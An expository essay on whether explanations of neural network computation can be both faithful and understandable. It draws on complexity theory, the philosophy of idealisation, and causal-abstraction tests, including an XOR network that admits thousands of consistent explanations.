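# Can explanations of a neural network's computation be both faithful and understandable?

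## The computation, and what a faithful and understandable explanation of it would be

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another. The formula contains adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them over a very large set of examples until the outputs come close to the right ones. The finished network may translate, write software or sort photographs. Its makers can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from the weights how the network does these tasks.

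Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Its explanations include wiring diagrams, equations, short programs and plain English sentences about what one part of a network does. Researchers want an explanation to be faithful, meaning true to how the network actually arrives at its output, and understandable to people. These two aims conflict because the actual process is enormous and people can follow only a short explanation.

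### How a transformer computes

Most of the networks discussed here are language models, and most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Their basic training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). To write a paragraph, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

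One example is CWM (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model released for research on programming, with public weights and dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model first looks up each token of the text in a table to get the token's embedding, a list of 6,144 numbers. From then on it keeps one list of that length for every position in the text, and each of its 64 layers in turn changes these lists.

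They change them by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the list at position i after layer l, a is what the layer's attention part adds, and f is what its feed-forward part adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each part of a layer multiplies the sum by a matrix of weights, computes something from the product, and adds the result back to the sum. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the parts have no other channel between them, so anything layer 10 contributes to layer 40 must pass through these lists.

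The attention part moves information between positions. Each CWM layer has 48 attention heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones within its range, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It blends information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the phrase "the red car", a head at "car" might take nearly all of its blend from "red" and so copy the colour across.

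The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, with 21,504 in each layer of CWM. A neuron in its simplest form takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a function that suppresses negative values, multiplies the result by a second set of weights, and adds the products to the stream. The number a neuron produces is its activation. Researchers also use this word for any other number or list of numbers the network computes along the way. Over 64 layers, CWM has 3,072 heads and about 1.4 million neurons, and each neuron computes a new activation at every position in the text.

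After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

All of this is multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, so in principle a person could do it with a pencil. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how long the job is. A model with N parameters needs roughly

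2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

operations per token. The first term comes from matrix multiplication, where each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts the same way. The second term covers the mixing of positions by attention. For CWM the first term is 64 billion. With a thousand tokens of context the second adds about 0.8 billion, little more than one percent.

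At one operation a second, without sleep, 64 billion operations take a little over 2,000 years. Someone who finished today would have had to start under the emperor Augustus, and would have processed one token. An answer of 500 tokens would take about a million years. CWM is also far from the largest model: the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. (The rule of two operations per parameter holds for dense models like CWM, in which every token passes through all the weights. It overcounts for designs that send each token through only some of them.)

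### Weights, trace and function

The 2,000-year figure measures the computation trace, which is the full list of arithmetic steps a network carries out on one input. The trace differs from the weights, which are the same for every input, and from the input-output function, which pairs every possible input with its output. Any of the three can be large while another is small.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) draws part of this distinction with decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of questions. A balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million endpoints is large, but it reaches any endpoint in about twenty steps. Conversely, a three-line program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n has a trace of a billion additions when n is one billion. The function it computes has a short description, n(n+1)/2.

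In a dense transformer, the trace for one token grows with the number of weights, since the computation uses nearly every weight once. No one could list the function's input-output pairs, because CWM has about 10^51 possible inputs of just ten tokens. We can't tell from the number of weights whether the function has a short description, as the adding program's function does.

Researchers have complete access to a network's weights and can record any trace of its computation. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with brains, whose inner operations nobody can measure or replay so fully. Even complete access leaves much of the problem of understanding unsolved, because a person who spent 2,000 years doing the arithmetic would get the right next token without knowing why it was right.

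Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to a compiled computer program without its source code. The weights correspond to the machine instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. We can read every instruction, but an instruction that adds 5 to a memory location means little until we know what the location holds, and the programmers' variable names are gone. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, distinguish two sources of opacity. Networks are large, and their parameters have no content of their own, because they are settings that happened to reduce error and no one chose them to stand for anything.

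The second problem is severe in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole stream, mixing all its coordinates, and rotated the matrices around it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect the 17th number in the list to mean anything. The stream is also crowded. Halfway through CWM, about 688,000 neurons have written into a list of 6,144 numbers, which is more than a hundred neurons per number.

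Olah leaves open the possibility that the task can be done. Compiled operating systems are also huge, and engineers have often managed to work them out, because code describes a program's behaviour far more briefly than a list of its inputs and outputs would. But Olah warns against expecting the resulting explanation to be short, which matters here because a person can use only a short one.

An explanation can cover a single output (why did the model predict "Paris" here?), the whole model, or something in between, such as how the model handles all questions about capitals. In a decision tree, the path of twenty questions explains one answer, but explaining the model requires the whole tree. Single outputs are easier to explain because the explanation can leave out any part of the network that plays no role on that input. However, the same explanation may fail on another input.

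### Faithful, plausible, understandable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. This leaves open what counts as reflecting that process. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate steps to match. For the adding program, the explanation "It computes n(n+1)/2" is behaviourally faithful but false as an account of the process, because the program never multiplies anything. This is harmless for someone who only wants the answers, but it makes the explanation wrong for someone who wants to know what happens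 when n is so large that the running total overflows the computer's memory cell.

Either kind of match needs two further specifications, a set of inputs and a tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues write the condition roughly like this: for every component f that the explanation covers,

d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where f* is the version of f that one could rebuild from the explanation alone, d is a measure of the difference between them over the chosen inputs, and ε is the largest difference one will accept. The rebuilding requirement rules out empty explanations. "This layer is a mathematical function" is true of every layer, and nobody could reconstruct one from it. The choice of inputs can decide the verdict. An account may hold on ordinary text and break down on text that someone designed to break it, or when an experimenter reaches into the network and changes an activation. (Causal abstraction, a stricter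 standard, is a requirement about changes of that last sort.)

Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat it that way. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They think it is too easy to find one counterexample and declare a method unfaithful, when the method could be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews and useless for question answering. This is sensible, but calling an explanation faithful is not very informative unless the researcher also states which inputs the claim covers and how large the error is.

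Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and a plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the reasons for it. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because they would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So users can approve of an explanation, and make better decisions with it, without it being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because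 people who could tell whether an explanation was correct would already understand the model.

The usual starting point for defining understandability is Lipton's notion of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition, and applies it by limiting the depth of its decision trees. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is vague, but given the limits of human cognition, the vagueness might cover only several orders of magnitude. Stepping through CWM's calculations would take more than seven orders of magnitude longer than an hour. Lipton also argues that no type of model is automatically simulatable, because a deep enough decision tree, or a linear formula with enough terms, can be harder to follow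 than a compact neural network.

The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that a person can simulate only a model that performs at or below human level, so the definition excludes the models people most want to understand. This is a reasonable objection to applying the test to the model itself, but a much weaker one to applying it to an explanation of the model. For the cases below, an explanation is understandable if it is short and familiar enough for a person to use it to predict or reason about what the model does. A familiar explanation relies on concepts, categories or quantities that people can name and use, such as "speech verb" or "the sum of the first two numbers". Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which every part has this kind of intuitive meaning. One practical test of whether an explanation is understandable is to show people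 the input and the explanation, but not the model, and ask them what the model will output. Jacovi and Goldberg credit this test to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

Schuster and Boge describe the resulting trade-off. The most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which no one can grasp, and each simplification makes it easier to grasp but less exact. One approach, which they take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, is to minimise a weighted sum of the explanation's error and size. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to fix the acceptable error first and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit. Their approach has the advantage that anyone who shortens an explanation must first state how much error they will accept.

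### Ablation and loss

Ablation, one of two tools used to measure faithfulness in almost every case, means removing or overwriting part of a network and seeing how the output changes. The experimenter may set a neuron's activation to zero, to its average value, or to its value on some other input. If an explanation is faithful, ablating the parts it describes as important should change the output, and ablating the parts it leaves out should hardly change it.

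Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, used ablation to compare written explanations of an image classifier's decisions. Some came from their own method, which finds the neurons that most influenced a decision and describes what those neurons detect. Others came from two systems that write fluent text about an image without tracing the classifier's decision process. Annotators read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of short descriptions. The researchers then masked those neurons and ran the classifier again. Its answer changed in 66 percent of cases with the neuron-based explanations, and in 20 and 19 percent with the others. The comparison slightly favored the neuron-based explanations, because they drew on the same neuron descriptions as the list. Still, the test measured changes in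 the classifier's answers, so how good the text sounded could not affect the result directly.

Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct ones. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Giving equal probability to each of CWM's 128,256 tokens would give 11.8. A researcher who thinks a model uses only a few dozen heads for some task can ablate everything else and report how much the loss rises. But because the loss is an average, it can stay nearly flat even when the explanation is badly wrong on some rare kind of input.

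We can use these measures to check how short a proposed explanation is, how much of the computation it preserves, and who has managed to use it. The general question is whether an explanation can be short enough for a person to understand and still be correct. One argument against this is that anything shorter than the computation must be wrong somewhere. We discuss that argument first, and then nine cases, ordered roughly from the smallest network to the largest and ending with tests on people.

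## The argument that a shorter explanation must be wrong

The argument assumes that any explanation simpler than a model must get the model wrong somewhere, and that an explanation which gets the model wrong is not faithful. If both premises are true, a faithful explanation has to be as complex as the model, and nobody could follow such an explanation of a large network.

Cynthia Rudin makes an influential version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which states that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A black box here is a model that is too complicated for people to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. An explanation is a second, simpler model that copies most of what the black box does. Rudin argues that a perfect copy would equal the original, so nobody would need the original. As long as there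 is a reason to keep the black box, its explanation must therefore differ from it on some inputs.

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and a user who can't tell which tenth can't trust any of them. This isn't quite right, because someone who can run both the model and the explanation can check whether they agree on the case at hand. But even when they agree, the explanation may use different variables from the model, as another of Rudin's examples shows. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula can reproduce the scores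 by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can read. A model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. This suggests that the task doesn't need a model as complicated as COMPAS, but the three rules don't explain COMPAS, because the two models may disagree about individual defendants. Rudin also allows that a black box could turn out to be equivalent to a simple model, in which case it was already interpretable.

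In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a paragraph could explain a modern AI model. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who makes a similar argument that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. They also say that compression loses the edge cases, which are often where the risks occur.

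Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some simplifications. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing each molecule. A weather forecast is also a short and inexact account of a complicated system, so their objection is mainly to explanations built up from neurons and circuits.

### What Kolmogorov complexity can prove

A proof that simpler explanations err needs a definition of "simpler". *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives f's output for every input. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching languages changes K(f) by at most about the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every f.

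Rao treats both the model and the explanation as functions from inputs to outputs, and defines two quantities:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

κ_f(δ) = the smallest complexity of any explanation whose error is at most δ

Three of the theorems matter here.

- κ_f(0) = K(f). An explanation with no error needs as many bits as the shortest program for the model's function.
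- If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The constant c depends only on the programming language. Rao calls this the complexity gap theorem.
- If K(f) ≤ C, then ε_f(C) = 0. A simple function has a perfect explanation that is just as simple.

The proof of the complexity gap theorem is by contradiction. Suppose that g is simpler than f by more than c bits, but that the two agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g, which has length K(g), also computes f. K(f) can therefore be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

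The proof is correct, and it relies on almost nothing specific to explanations. For the same reason, nobody can shrink a file below the length of its shortest lossless description. The conclusion is also weak, because it only guarantees that the explanation fails on at least one input. An explanation of CWM that was right on all but one of its 10^51 ten-token inputs would be consistent with the theorem, and most people would be very happy with it.

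Rao states that κ_f(0) = K(f) for both the average error and the worst error on any input. For the average error, this holds only if every input has some chance of occurring. If a model follows a simple rule on every input that occurs but behaves erratically on inputs that never do, the simple rule has an average error of zero even though the whole function is complicated.

K(f) depends only on the function, not on the number of weights or the length of the computation trace. If someone duplicates every hidden neuron in a network and halves the weights leading out of each copy, the network grows but its outputs, and therefore K(f), stay the same. K(f) cannot exceed the size of the weights file plus a short program to run it, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's terabytes are only an upper bound. No algorithm can compute K for arbitrary functions, so there is no general way to find out how far below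 that bound the true value lies.

The ceiling can be extremely loose. If a researcher trains a network on examples generated by a short script, with every random choice fixed in advance, the script and the training code together form a program that reproduces the network exactly. K(f) is then at most a few pages of code, however many weights the network has. Yet nobody would learn how the network works by reading those pages, because a short program can take a month to run and contain no concept that a reader recognises. This example counts against Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function.

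Rao also concludes that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. This follows only if capable models compute functions that no short program can compute, which the theorems do not show.

### Functions of 20 bits

A small example shows how much depends on the function. A function that takes a string of 20 zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so we can write any such function as a table with 1,048,576 one-bit entries.

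One of these functions is parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. That sentence is a complete explanation, correct on every input, and it would still be correct for a network that computed parity with a billion weights. The explanation is short even though parity depends on its whole input. Flipping any one of the 20 bits changes the output.

Rao's counting lemma shows that if each entry in the table is set by a coin toss, the function almost certainly has no short explanation. There are 2 programs of one bit, 4 of two bits, and so on, so there are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of up to k bits, and each computes at most one function. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, so fewer than one table in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself.

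Allowing some wrong answers helps, but not by much at first. If a share e of the answers may be wrong, a typical random table needs about

(1 − H(e)) × 1,048,576 bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

H is the binary entropy. It appears because one program can now be used for every table that differs from its output in at most a fraction e of the entries, and there are roughly 2^(H(e) × 1,048,576) such tables.

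| Wrong answers allowed | Bits needed for a typical random table |
|---|---|
| none | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 |
| 45% | 7,600 |

The last row is just under a kilobyte, the size of Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph. A kilobyte about a random table gets 45 percent of the answers wrong, where a coin toss would get 50 percent wrong. (Rao claims something harsher for random functions, namely that any explanation slightly shorter than the table errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. That is too strong, since 198,000 bits are enough to get the error down to a quarter. The proof adds up a small probability over all the short programs, but there are so many programs that the total comes to far more than 1 and rules nothing out.)

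Trained networks differ from random tables, in which no entry can be predicted from the others. A useful network gives good answers on inputs that weren't in its training data, so it must have learned some regularity. But a large language model also stores many facts that don't follow from one another. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits of information, so storing a million people's birthdays would take about a megabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that no paragraph could reproduce everything such a model does, but a paragraph might still explain how the model looks up a birthday.

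Whether networks work in ways that people can describe is an empirical question. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it "just an assumption" that they do, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Counting programs can't settle the question, because the count covers all possible functions and training produces only a few of them.

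### Short explanations that are hard to find

A short explanation may exist but be too hard to find. For example, if a short encryption program filled in the table of 20-bit functions, the table would look random to anyone without the key. Computer scientists have studied how the time needed to find an explanation grows with the size of the model.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose editor uses a machine-learning system to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. The author might instead ask for a sufficient reason, meaning a few facts that guarantee rejection regardless of the rest of the paper. For example, the system might reject every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The author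 might also ask how many of the possible papers with certain features would be accepted.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are for three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first is decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. The second is perceptrons, which are linear models that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The third is multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks built from layers like the feed-forward parts of a transformer.

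| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most k inputs that flips the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many completions does the model accept? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

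"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No such method is known for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One can at least check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but no quick check is known for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in the table. The obvious way to confirm that five inputs out of 20 force the network's answer is to try all 32,768 settings of the other 15. With 300 other inputs, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe.

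The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. Even for an ordinary decision tree, though, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. A person can read off the path that led to an answer, but the path may include questions that made no difference.

While those questions concern a model's inputs, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study its internal parts in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A smaller circuit gives a shorter explanation. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work on one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to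 work on all inputs. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem remains hard even if the algorithm may make random choices or occasionally fail, or if the network has few layers.

Some weaker requirements are easy to meet. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. One can find such a circuit for a given input by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit consists of the neurons present just before the change, and the last one removed is the neuron known to be necessary. Many of the others may not be needed. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much the same way, deleting one component at a time if its removal has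 little effect. They think this helps to explain why researchers often find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour on a test set but contain unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

These results all describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete and still have methods that solve most of the instances people care about, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such methods to find circuits that need to work on only one input. They are less hopeful that trained networks have a structure that makes the general problem easy, and say the evidence so far is against it. Still, researchers have found explanations of a few small trained networks and proved bounds on the explanations' errors.

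### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Suppose a function of 20 bits outputs the parity of the last 19 when the first bit is 0, and follows a random table when the first bit is 1. Its shortest complete description takes about 524,000 bits, nearly all of them for the random table. The explanation "when the first bit is 0, the output is the parity of the other 19" takes one line and is correct for every input it covers, which is half of them. Rao's theorem does not apply to this explanation, because the theorem assumes that an explanation gives an answer for every input. A shorter explanation can therefore be incomplete without being wrong.

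*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) draws this distinction for models in general: a model is incomplete if it lacks some feature of the thing it represents, and incorrect if it asserts that the feature does not exist. The claim "this attention head copies names" can be true even if other heads also copy names, but adding "only" would make it false in that case. Similarly, the explanation of how a model looks up birthdays is true even though it leaves out a megabyte of birthdays.

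An explanation can avoid error by leaving out nearly everything. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps might accurately show which parts of the image the network used, but they don't help explain why it scored one answer higher than the other.

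Many explanations go further and include false statements. Philosophers of science have a well-developed defense of this practice, which is that scientists do it constantly. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) applies this defense to methods such as LIME. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple linear formula to the responses. For a rejected loan application, the formula might show that income mattered a great deal and the applicant's address hardly at all. The model itself does not compute a linear formula, and the two may disagree on applications unlike that one.

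Fleisher sets out an argument against LIME. The explanation computes a different function from the model, and it is not perfectly accurate about the model. An explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding, so LIME gives none. Fleisher accepts that LIME has both defects but denies that they prevent understanding.

The standard counterexample is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. Its usual derivation treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted by Fleisher, writes, "There are no such molecules". Yet a student who learns the law understands something about gases. On Elgin's view, a deliberate falsehood of this kind can be informative. When the derivation sets the attraction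 between molecules to zero, a competent reader learns that the attraction makes no important difference under ordinary conditions.

Angela Potochnik, another philosopher whose work Fleisher uses, defends more extreme falsehoods. Vampire bats share blood with neighbours that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although population size and sexual reproduction both affect how bats evolve. The biologists leave these factors out because they would obscure the pattern they want to show, that helping benefits a bat when the other bat returns the favour. Potochnik thinks science mostly aims to find causal patterns like this one, which hold over a limited range and have exceptions.

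Fleisher uses these cases to identify three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, it marks some factors as unimportant, or it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. LIME's formulas show all three. Fleisher adds that the signs can mislead, and that an idealised model must also predict well.

I would not put much weight on the three signs by themselves, one might say on Rudin's behalf, since ProPublica's formula had them too.

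The formula was simple, treated other factors as unimportant, and singled out one pattern, but the account of causation Fleisher adopts rules it out. On that account, X causes Y if changing X while holding the other factors fixed changes Y. If COMPAS does not use race, changing a defendant's recorded race while leaving age and criminal history alone would not change the score, and the formula would be wrong about the one thing it was supposed to explain. Anyone with access to the model can run this test.

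### Knowing where an explanation fails

The comparison with physics has a weak point. An idealisation helps only someone who knows where it fails, and physicists know this about the ideal gas law. They have a more accurate formula, the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the pressures given by the two formulas differ by less than half a percent. If the same gas is compressed into half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Engineers can look up which formula a job requires.

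Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a simplification that went badly. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Sullivan, who defends idealisation against Rudin, points out that the ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the simplification. A plausible difference is that people used the nitrogen model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and the error directly affected that decision.

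Researchers usually have no equivalent of the van der Waals equation for a neural network. The accurate account is the network itself, which they can run but can't understand by inspecting it. Fleisher concedes that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, sometimes rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that people can deliberately fool some of these methods. He replies that scientists who model bats and the climate are in the same position, and judge their models by how well they predict. But comparing methods with each other gives limited reassurance because, as Schuster and Boge note, there is usually no known correct explanation to check against, and several methods can agree and all be wrong.

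Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is strongest here. An explanation that is right on 99 percent of inputs may be of little use for safety if the dangerous behaviour occurs on the other 1 percent. A good explanation may even make matters worse, because people who have found a general pattern tend to overlook its exceptions.

As models grow, explanations that people can follow must leave out an ever larger share of the detail. Sarkar concludes that explanation may never keep up with complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. People routinely explain themselves without describing their neurons, and "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" is a good explanation for being late to work. Theories can also be useful while being wrong. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries with a system that put the Earth at the centre. Most uses of AI are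 also mundane, and a spelling corrector that misses technical terms still saves its user time.

These examples work because someone can easily notice the failures or tolerate them. The user of the spelling corrector reads the document afterwards and can catch mistakes. The old astronomy was accurate enough to predict where Mars would appear in the sky, but it would have been a poor guide for sending a spacecraft there. For a medical diagnosis or a parole decision, the user needs to know beforehand whether the explanation covers the case.

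How well we can know where an explanation disagrees with the model depends heavily on the number of possible inputs. For a function of two bits, a person can check all four inputs by hand, though many different explanations of the same network can match on all four. For a function of 20 bits, a computer can check all 1,048,576 inputs and list every disagreement. For a language model, it can only test a sample. If 10,000 random tests found no disagreement, we could be 95 percent confident that the explanation fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind tested, but we would not know which ones.

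## A network for exclusive-or that many explanations fit

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a function of two bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. We can describe it as "either input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round". These descriptions give the same answers on all four possible inputs, but through different steps. To choose between them as explanations of a given network, we need to know when a step in an explanation correctly summarises something inside the network.

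### Swapping activations

Causal abstraction is the most developed answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies it by matching each concept in an explanation with its own group of activations. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if the two always give the same output after a concept is changed in the explanation and the matching change is made to the activations.

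Their example is a network that takes three digits a, b and c and outputs their sum. Someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, a researcher picks a place L in the network that might hold S, runs the network on (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at L. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but overwrites L with the recorded activations. If L holds S, the network now has S = 9 and c = 3, so it should output 12. The general condition is

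output for (a, b, c), with L taken from (a′, b′, c′) = a′ + b′ + c

One successful swap is only weak evidence that L holds a + b. If L held b + c, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12, and a + c would give 12 too, because each digit of the second input is 3 larger than the matching digit of the first. Recording L from (4, 6, 9) separates the three hypotheses, because the output would be 13 if L holds a + b, 16 if it holds b + c and 15 if it holds a + c. The 1,000 inputs form a million ordered pairs, and a computer can try them all on a small network.

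Suppose that every swap gives the output that the explanation predicts, including swaps at the place said to hold c. The explanation then leaves out a great deal but, unlike an idealisation, includes nothing false. For example, the activations at L might be fifty numbers that vary with c as well as with S. Each swap copied any trace of c in those numbers, yet the output still depended on c as it was in the current input, so the trace makes no difference to the output.

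The test is stricter than probing, in which researchers train a second model to predict a concept from the activations. A probe can detect S in activations that the rest of the network does not use, even though swapping those activations would not change the output.

Large networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. Geiger and colleagues tried this on two language networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every" and "no". A classifier based on the language model BERT got 88 percent of the answers right, and its activations partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such match, so the test can reject an explanation. *Combining Causal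 Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the sum of three numbers in GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: no addition yet, each of the three partial sums, and the full total.

A network may also spread a concept over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore allows the researcher to translate the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function, make the swap there, and translate back. The function is often a rotation, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. The translation and the choice of which coordinates hold which concept together form a map from the network to the concepts.

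### 45,702 explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on zeros and ones with random noise added until it computed XOR perfectly.

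One search started from circuits, which here include connections as well as neurons. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. A logic gate is a simple function of one or two bits, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both are 1, or NOR, which outputs 1 only when neither is. They found 45,543 consistent ways to assign gates to neurons, an average of about 536 per circuit.

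The other search started from algorithms. The researchers wrote two ways of building XOR from gates and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm. So the stricter test also failed to identify a single algorithm or location.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network of the same shape. Some differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that none of the four inputs produces. Grouping the readings by the value they give each neuron on those four inputs leaves 6 groups, which differ only in where they place the cutoff between a neuron's high and low activations.

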